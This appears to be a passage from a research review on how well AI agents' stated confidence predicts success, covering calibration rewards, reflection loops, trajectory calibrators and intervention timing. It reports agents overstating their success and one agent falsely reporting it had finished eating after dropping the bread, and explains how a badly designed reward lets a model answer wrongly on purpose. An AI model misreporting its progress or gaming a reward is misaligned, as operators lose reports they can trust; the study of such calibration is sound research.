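For all three models, estimates made before starting a task distinguished successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, which involved a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success because the exact name of the setting was hard to know. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

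However, the 95% confidence intervals are too wide to establish this pattern. The interval for GPT's AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, it was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Most of the estimates may be no better than chance. Gemini succeeded only 22 times, so there are few successes to compare with its failures. All the tasks were coding tasks with a clear pass or fail.

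The reviewers also had read-only access, so they could not see the test results. The estimates therefore measure how well these models judge code by reading it, without the better evidence available to an agent that can run its own tests.

A second opinion from another model did not help much. Before starting work, all three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed or fail for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. A preference for their own work therefore cannot explain the models' general overconfidence.

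#### Looking for bugs and rescaling

Asking the reviewer to search for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

The request to search for faults lowered GPT's confidence about equally on patches that worked (11 points) and patches that failed (12 points). Confidence fell more on failed patches than on working ones for Claude (16 points versus 8) and Gemini (18 versus 5), which suggests that the search found some real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

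Platt scaling, a simple rescaling method, calibrated GPT's estimates much better than the bug search did. It fits an S-shaped curve, with two adjustable numbers, that converts each raw estimate into a probability. Applying it to GPT's ordinary reviews reduced the ECE to 0.01.

Rescaling fixed the average level of GPT's estimates, but the operator would still not know which patches to check. With an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled estimates can't do much better than reporting about 35% every time, which would also be well calibrated. The low ECE probably wouldn't recur on 100 new tasks, where even a perfectly calibrated agent would usually have an ECE above 0.01 because its success rate would vary by about five points by chance.

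### Search and code execution

The tools an agent uses can also change its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a 3-billion-parameter model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in three conditions: without tools, with a tool it was prompted to use, and with a tool it was trained to use through reinforcement learning.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
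|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Confidence in wrong answers rose by 7 to 11 percentage points when models were trained to use search, and fell by 8 to 10 points when they were trained to use code. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model may treat a page that shares words with the question as evidence for its answer.

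The explanation is plausible, but the type of question may have caused some of the difference, because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics. Without a tool, confidence in wrong mathematical answers was already 97%, which left little room for it to rise. With code execution, the model was still far too confident, at 87% or more on answers that were all wrong.

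#### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with a reward for both correct answers and accurate confidence. An existing reward of this kind is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the agent's true chance of being right is p and it reports q = p, its average reward is p². Raising its chance from 0 to 30% therefore earns only 0.09, so an agent has little reason to work on questions it usually gets wrong. With this reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%.

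Their alternative keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart:

correct answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
wrong answer: −β₂q²

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, the best report is still q = p, and the average reward becomes p + βp², so the agent gains at least 0.3 by raising its chance of being correct to 30%. If the two weights differ, the rule is no longer proper. For example, when β₁ is twice β₂, an agent with a 50% chance of being correct does best by reporting 67%.

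The table compares this method with training for correct answers alone, on SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions that neither method used for training.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% → 36.6% | 0.61 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% → 40.9% | 0.44 → 0.15 | 0.78 → 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2% → 41.8% | 0.29 → 0.11 | 0.87 → 0.93 |

Accuracy barely changed and AUROC rose, so the training did more than lower every estimate. The results were weaker on the two question sets that supplied the training data, where ECE stayed between 0.24 and 0.33. After the same kind of training, a code-using agent's ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500 but remained above 0.5 on the much harder AIME problems. None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters, so the effect on frontier models is unknown.

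### Confidence that ranks outcomes

An agent can have low confidence because the next action is difficult or because the request is incomplete, as when a user asks for a shirt without giving a size. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asked agents to give separate scores at every step for their confidence that the chosen action would make progress and their uncertainty about the request. If the uncertainty score reached 0.5, the agent had to ask the user for clarification.

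Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which had details removed. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification in 48% of the incomplete ones, and 94% of the tasks where it asked were incomplete. It did much worse on the shopping tasks, where the corresponding figures were 11% and 27%. Averaged over the five models, using two separate numbers instead of a single confidence figure gave a better balance of necessary and unnecessary questions.

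GPT-5.1's confidence in its last action was often higher when it succeeded at the task than when it failed. With a basic prompt that asked for one confidence figure, its AUROC for task success was 0.86 on the ordinary shopping tasks and 0.85 on the household tasks, but only 0.42 on tasks that used copies of real websites. When the agent could see its earlier confidence reports, the AUROC was 0.81 on the shopping tasks, 0.95 on the household tasks and 0.71 on the copied websites.

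The same confidence scores greatly overstated the probability of success. GPT-5.1's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.24 and 0.66 across the tasks and prompts. Matsnev suggests that an agent tends to justify an action once it has committed to it, and concludes that the agent's confidence needs recalibration before it is read as a probability.

Part of the gap may come from the agent rating whether its action would make progress, while the evaluation scored whether the whole task succeeded. An agent could be right to have 95% confidence in each of 20 actions and still complete only 36% of its tasks.

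Multiplying the confidence figures might seem to solve this, and on the household tasks it appeared to work, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. But when Matsnev replaced the agent's figures with random numbers between 0 and 1, the AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94. Using 1 divided by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed runs were longer, and a product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every extra step, so the score mostly measured length. (Matsnev's formula takes a root that should remove most of this effect, but the reported calibration errors fit a plain product.)

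### When confidence becomes informative

An agent's confidence may also be about a plan it later drops. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on hard research questions that required repeated web searches, and asked the models for a confidence figure at every step. Halfway through, these figures predicted eventual success with an average AUROC of 0.60, and token probabilities did no better. At the last step, the AUROC for the confidence figures was 0.85.

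Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change, such as a decision to try a different approach, and runs averaged 8.5 changes. A bad search often does little harm in this kind of work because the agent can abandon it, so the agent's confidence in that search is only weakly related to the final answer. Once the agent settled on an answer, its confidence was 15 points above the average for the first 70% of the run in successful runs, and 6 points below it in failed ones.

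The agents' confidence was poorly calibrated throughout the runs. Halfway through, their average confidence that they would succeed was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, which reduced the expected calibration error from 0.46 to 0.34.

Actions on a computer are harder to undo because commands change files that later steps depend on. On command-line tasks, three of the models predicted their own success with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. These scores are much higher than those on Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks, probably in part because the command-line agents rated their work while running commands and seeing the results. The command-line tasks may also have varied more in difficulty, which makes successes easier to tell from failures.

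### Newer models

Some measurements from autumn 2026 show smaller gaps between predicted and actual success, but overconfidence is still common. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions as an agent with about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a large open model, was overconfident by 13 and 15 percentage points on two sets of tasks, while two models with 9 billion parameters were overconfident by 22 to 41 points.

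It is hard to tell how much of this is better self-knowledge. GLM-5.2 completed 73% of the first set of tasks, about twice GPT's rate in Kaddour and colleagues' study. A model that reported 86% on every task would be overconfident by 13 points at a 73% success rate and by 51 points at 35%. GLM-5.2's Brier score of 0.21 is also no better than the 0.20 it would get on individual attempts if it always reported 73%.

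In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt computer programs and then estimated their own test scores from 0 to 100. These are estimates of quality, not probabilities of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points. Of the two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol still overrated its work, while Opus 5 usually underrated its own by more than 10 points. But the two are hard to compare because Opus 5 averaged about 97% on the tests, which left almost no room to guess too high. On a program where the two newer models scored 7% and 14.5%, both guessed around 70%.

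There are some stronger signs of improvement in discrimination. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as agents in a simulated home. After each task, the agent listed the requirements it had met and gave its confidence that the list was exactly right. The AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.86, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary reviews. However, the tasks ranged from waving a hand to chores with several parts, and the agents rated their confidence in the accuracy of the report, not in the success of the task. The ECE was still between 0.09 and 0.35.

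Yang and colleagues also observed that an agent's mistaken belief about one step can affect its forecast. In some runs, the software gave no error message when it made the agent drop an object or ignored its command. One agent dropped the bread it was supposed to eat, saw its empty hand and reported that it had finished eating, although the bread was visible on the floor. When agents changed their forecasts while reporting progress that had not happened, their predicted completion rose by an average of 31 percentage points and the accuracy of the forecasts fell by 27.

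Agents may not predict their own success more accurately when they do more computation before answering. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents on long, specialised tasks overestimated their own scores on average, and that the reasoning setting had almost no effect on the size of the error. Giving the agents more information about the task reduced the error.

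## Control loops and training that use an agent's confidence

An agent can use its confidence while it works, for example by reconsidering a step it is unsure about. This helps only if the confidence figure carries some information, and the coding agents described earlier were far too confident. Some researchers build a control loop around whatever confidence the agent states, while others correct the figure afterwards or train the agent to report a more accurate one.

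### Reflection when confidence is low

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a control loop, AUQ, that works with an ordinary language model. Like Gubernaut, it changes what the model reads and needs no training. Each step of a task goes as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, states its confidence from 0 to 1 and writes down its doubts.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, 0.85 by default, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the software asks the model to address the doubts it wrote down, and draws three new proposals.
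3. The software gives each distinct action a score, which is the total confidence of the samples that proposed it, divided by three. The action with the highest score wins.
4. If the winning score is still below the threshold and the agent has been working from only its last five steps, the software reloads the full history and repeats the reflection once.
5. The agent acts, and its memory keeps the action, the confidence and the doubts for later steps to take into account.

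Suppose two samples propose opening a drawer, with confidence 0.9 and 0.8, and the third proposes walking to the desk, with confidence 0.95. The drawer scores 0.57 and the desk 0.32. The drawer scores higher but is still below the threshold, so the software reloads the history. Any disagreement among the three samples causes a reload, because two matching samples can score at most 0.67, which is also below the threshold.

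Zhang and colleagues tested the loop on 140 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld and 140 tasks in the simulated online shop WebShop. They also tested the memory and the reflection separately. They measured calibration by comparing the agent's confidence at its last step with the outcome of the task.

| Version | ALFWorld: success | ALFWorld: ECE | WebShop: success | WebShop: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
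| No loop | 63.6% | 0.306 | 29.3% | 0.335 |
| Memory only | 65.7% | 0.109 | 31.4% | 0.185 |
| Reflection only | 72.9% | 0.205 | 38.6% | 0.209 |
| Full loop | 74.3% | 0.174 | 42.9% | 0.188 |

Memory alone gave the best calibration but added only three successes in each set of tasks. Reflection produced most of the extra successes but improved calibration less. One reason may be that reflection nearly always raises the agent's confidence. In tests of different thresholds, confidence rose after 92% to 99% of reflections, often by more in runs that failed. Zhang and colleagues use the term "delusional confirmation" for cases where reflection makes the agent more confident in a bad plan. A high confidence score is therefore weaker evidence of success after reflection than the same score before it.

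On ALFWorld, the final-step AUROC was 0.968 with the full loop. It was already 0.913 without the loop, probably because an agent at its last step can often see whether it has reached the goal. A controller needs an earlier warning. The lowest confidence at any step of a run had an AUROC of 0.791 with the loop and 0.667 without it.

The evidence that confidence-triggered reflection beats plain voting is weaker. An agent that drew six proposals at every step and took the most common one succeeded at 69.5% of the ALFWorld tasks and 37.1% of the WebShop tasks. AUQ scored 4.8 and 5.8 points higher, but each lead is only about one standard error. In open-ended research, AUQ raised the average score of reports by Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.6 to 52.0 out of 100, but the same model judged the reports.

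The amount of computation depends heavily on the threshold. With the full history available, raising it from 0.85 to 0.9 increased ALFWorld success from 87.9% to 92.1%, but it also raised the share of steps that triggered reflection from about 35% to 77% and the reported number of model calls from 1,000 to 2,097. The reported call totals match the number of triggered steps, so they seem to omit the ordinary call at every step and to count each reflection once, although it draws three samples. Including these would bring the totals to at least 5,800 calls at 0.85 and 9,000 at 0.9. AUQ offsets part of this increase by finishing sooner. On ALFWorld tasks that the agent completed both with and without the loop, it averaged 13.7 steps with the loop and 16.2 without.

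### Why confident errors escape the loop

The loop does not correct mistakes the agent makes with high confidence. If 20 of an agent's 100 steps are wrong and it states a confidence below 0.85 on only five of those, even perfect reflection would leave 15 errors. A higher threshold helps only if the agent is less confident on its wrong steps than on its right ones.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *From Uncertainty to Action* that Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of exactly 1.0 at 86% of its steps. If reflection is triggered when confidence falls below a threshold, a threshold of 1 or less skips all of those steps, and a threshold above 1 triggers reflection at every step.

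They also tested AUQ's trigger with two open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. The software intervened at most once per run, either during the run or by rolling it back after it finished. In ten of the twelve comparisons, the average score changed by no more than 1.3 points. Both exceptions were with Qwen 3.6 on ALFWorld, where success rose from 52.5% to 62.4% with rollback and to 68.2% with intervention during the run. Success was 69.0% when the software intervened in every run regardless of confidence, so those gains are weak evidence that confidence picked the right runs.

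Li and colleagues tested only part of AUQ, leaving out its memory and its three-sample reflection. The memory may make an agent more willing to state doubts, and in Zhang and colleagues' own tests the trigger fired often. But AUQ cannot detect when its threshold is too low. Controllers that hold the error rate at a chosen level do adjust after confident mistakes, if someone reports the mistakes.

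### Correcting the figure after the run

Three of AUQ's five developers also built a calibrator that ignores what the agent says about itself. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, call the method Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). It takes the probabilities of all the tokens the agent produced during a run and summarises them in 48 numbers, which fall into four groups:

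- how confidence changes from one step to the next
- how much token probabilities vary within a step
- how uncertain the model was at the first and last steps
- how many steps and tokens the run took

A logistic model then converts the 48 numbers, x, into a probability of success:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to past runs with known outcomes. One version of this procedure sets most of the weights to zero, which reduces the risk of fitting noise when there are only a few hundred runs.

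The table compares this version with the average token probability at the last step, before and after temperature scaling. The tests are factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Test | Last step: ECE | Last step: AUROC | Scaled: ECE | Scaled: AUROC | HTC: ECE | HTC: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.068 | 0.752 |
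| GPQA | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.686 | 0.604 | 0.436 | 0.628 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

The most impressive-looking fall in ECE, on HLE, is the least informative, because HTC seems mainly to have learned that the agent usually fails this exam. The last-step Brier score was 0.561. If confidence was fairly constant, subtracting the squared calibration gap leaves 0.561 − 0.686² ≈ 0.09, which corresponds to a success rate of about 10%. An agent that reported 10% confidence every time would have a Brier score of 0.09, and HTC's was 0.090.

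Temperature scaling can't lower a confidence from above 50% to below it, however rarely the agent succeeds, because it only divides the log-odds by a constant. Platt scaling would have been a fairer baseline because it can also shift the whole curve down. The rise in AUROC on GPQA is better evidence for HTC, because no rescaling of a single confidence figure would produce it.

#### Transfer to other questions

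A calibrator fitted on SimpleQA and applied without changes to HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, did as well as one fitted on HotpotQA (ECE 0.070 against 0.082). The SimpleQA calibrator did worse on GPQA than one fitted on GPQA, with a higher ECE (0.304 against 0.102) and a lower AUROC.

A calibrator transferred from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, to HLE ranked the runs as well as one fitted directly to HLE, with an AUROC of 0.645 in both cases. But its overall confidence level was badly wrong, with an ECE of 0.504 instead of 0.031, most likely because agents succeed much more often on MMLU-Pro. An operator could correct this with a sample of labelled results from the new tasks.

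Zhang and colleagues also fitted one calibrator on seven question sets and applied it to GAIA, a test of planning and tool use. This calibrator had a lower ECE than one fitted on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142) but also a lower AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). Its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from reporting 50% every time.

HTC takes almost no computation, but it needs access to token probabilities. In these experiments it scored only finished runs, so it could help an operator decide whether to accept a result, but not whether to stop an agent halfway.

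### A reward for honest confidence

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning models pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess then costs nothing, however confidently the model states it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed the reward c − (q − c)², which Xuan and colleagues later modified for search agents. It subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward c, with q as the stated confidence. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², which equals 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is

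p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% earns 0.36 on average and reporting 90% earns 0.27. Honest reporting earns p² on average, so the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right, such as one with an 80% chance, which earns 0.64 when reported honestly.

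The reward needs its correctness term. If a model received only −(q − c)², it could give an answer it knew to be wrong, report 0% confidence and earn the maximum of 0. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, honestly reported as 60%, would earn −0.24 on average. With the full reward, the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, but the answer reported at 60% earns 0.36 on average.

Not every proper scoring rule works in place of the Brier score. With the logarithmic rule, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct earns an average reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is −0.19, so the model does better by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence, which earns 0. Giving its best answer earns more only when p is above about 0.65. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded rules avoid this problem if the designer gives correctness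 enough weight.

#### Results on familiar and new questions

The derivation shows which behaviour receives the highest reward, but training may not produce that behaviour. Damani and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions with some of the evidence removed, and another copy on mathematics. They compared their reward with the ordinary correctness reward, and with a second model of the same size trained to judge the first one's answers.

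| Method | Training task: accuracy | Training task: ECE | Training task: AUROC | New tests: accuracy | New tests: ECE | New tests: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
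| Maths, second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Maths, calibration reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The calibration reward reduced accuracy only slightly and made the confidence figures informative where they had been no better than chance. Part of the improvement again comes from learning the average accuracy. On HotpotQA, the trained model's Brier score was 0.21, while reporting 62% every time would give 0.24. The second model was also better at ranking answers in mathematics, but it needs a separate pass through another large network.

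Calibration carried over only partly to new tests. The trained model's expected calibration error there was 0.21, about half the untrained model's 0.40 but far above the 0.03 on familiar questions. On unfamiliar question sets, the model's confidence in contradictory answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

The trained model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before it stated its confidence, which raised the average length of its HotpotQA responses from 92 tokens to 249. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward.

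One experiment used the improved confidence figures to weight votes. The model answered each question several times, and each answer counted in proportion to its confidence. If three samples give one answer at 30% confidence and two give another at 80%, the second answer wins by 1.6 to 0.9, although it would lose a simple majority vote. Weighted voting was more accurate than majority voting on average across seven question sets.

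### Scoring each step against the final outcome

Damani and colleagues' model gives one answer and one confidence figure. An agent on a long task needs a figure at every step, and Hathidara trains it with the reward

1 − (q − Y)²

where q is the confidence at that step and Y is 1 if the whole run eventually succeeds. During live training, the agent attempts each task six times. Every step of an attempt takes that attempt's outcome as its label.

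Hathidara first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on recorded runs. The AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld (another text game), and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop. But a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. Failed runs tend to be longer, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. After Hathidara removed what the formula could predict, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81. The WebShop figure is based on only about 20 successes.

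An agent's confidence can also have a high AUROC because the agent recognises hard tasks. Suppose it succeeds at 90% of its attempts at one task and 10% of its attempts at another, and always reports those rates as its confidence. The AUROC over all attempts is 0.90, but among attempts at the same task it is 0.50, because they all have the same confidence. This agent's confidence would help an operator decide which task to hand to a person, but not which attempts at a task to abandon.

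Hathidara used live training on ALFWorld to separate the two abilities. Over the first three steps, the AUROC across all attempts rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward version. At the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, it rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The AUROC did not detectably improve among attempts at the same task, but that comparison could have missed a small effect. It used only 7 to 13 tasks because it needs tasks with both successes and failures before and after training.

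The labels would tend to produce this pattern. If all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step, including the first. The agent learns what distinguishes a good attempt only from tasks with mixed results.

The fall in ECE mentioned earlier came largely from lower confidence. Average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while 5.7% of steps were in successful runs. An agent that reported 5.7% at every step would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

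Training had a mixed effect on decisions. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% belonged to successful runs before training and 56% to 66% did afterward. But if an operator let the agent attempt only the half of the tasks with the highest average early confidence, its success rate on them would be about 36% before training and 35% to 36% after. The agent's overall success rate stayed near 20%.

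On TextWorld, live training did improve the ranking of attempts at the same task during the first three steps. Hathidara could not tell whether the calibration reward caused this, because training also made the agent state its confidence more consistently. This agent had trained on TextWorld, so the result shows that the method works in a second game, but not that calibration transfers between games.

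### When an intervention helps

Predicting an agent's failure accurately is useful only if the agent can use the prediction to do better. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model that predicted whether an agent's run would fail with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. One model, MiniMax-M2.1, answered 64% of HotpotQA questions correctly without intervention, but 38% or fewer with most forms of intervention.

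They explain this with a simple calculation. If f is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failures that intervention rescues and d is the share of successes it ruins, success changes by

f·r − (1 − f)·d

Warnings produce a net gain only when the failure rate f is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld with a small Qwen model, r was 12% and d was 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. The model failed 89% of the time, so warnings were expected to help. In the full test, they raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

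The same calculation shows why AUQ did well on ALFWorld. It completed 20 of the 51 tasks that the plain agent failed (r = 39%) and failed 5 of the 89 that the plain agent completed (d = 6%). At these rates, intervention raises the success rate whenever the plain agent fails more than about 13% of tasks, and this one failed 36%. Some of these outcomes would also change if the plain agent ran again, particularly where its original success was lucky, so r and d do not measure the effect of intervention alone.

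Better calibration did not reliably improve the critic's interventions. Temperature scaling reduced the critic's ECE for the Qwen model from 0.245 to 0.136. On HotpotQA, success then rose from 53.3% to 54.7% when the software undid actions, but fell from 51.3% to 49.7% when it gave warnings. The model scored 57.0% without interventions, and no threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 did better. Random interventions at the same rate as the critic's gave 49%, close to the critic's 51% in the same comparison. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, on questions the agent would have answered correctly straight away.

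The right moment to intervene is also hard to infer from uncertainty. Li and colleagues took 1,864 recorded runs and intervened at every step except the last, with four kinds of help, such as a critique or advice from a stronger model. After each intervention they let the agent finish, about 82,000 times in all. On AppWorld, the signals that best identified failing runs differed from those that best identified the step where help would work. The best signal for locating that step had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the measured benefit of advice based on past failures.

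They used these measurements to train a predictor of the benefit, and set its threshold to limit how often it would disturb successful runs. Using the predictor raised the average score in all twelve comparisons, by a mean of 7.8 points. For Gemma on AppWorld, rolling back the finished runs that the predictor flagged raised the score from 69.0% to 73.4%, while a version trained on failure labels reached 69.3%. The gap was smaller when the software intervened during the run (73.6% against 72.5%). The main drawback is that each new agent, set of tasks and kind of help needs its own set of repeated runs.

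Running the agent twice and keeping the better result avoids disrupting a good run. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that always choosing the better of two finished attempts on HotpotQA would raise success by 7 to 11 points, compared with 4 to 8 points for intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail. Choosing well requires a confidence figure that separates good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Hathidara's training did not clearly improve this separation on ALFWorld.
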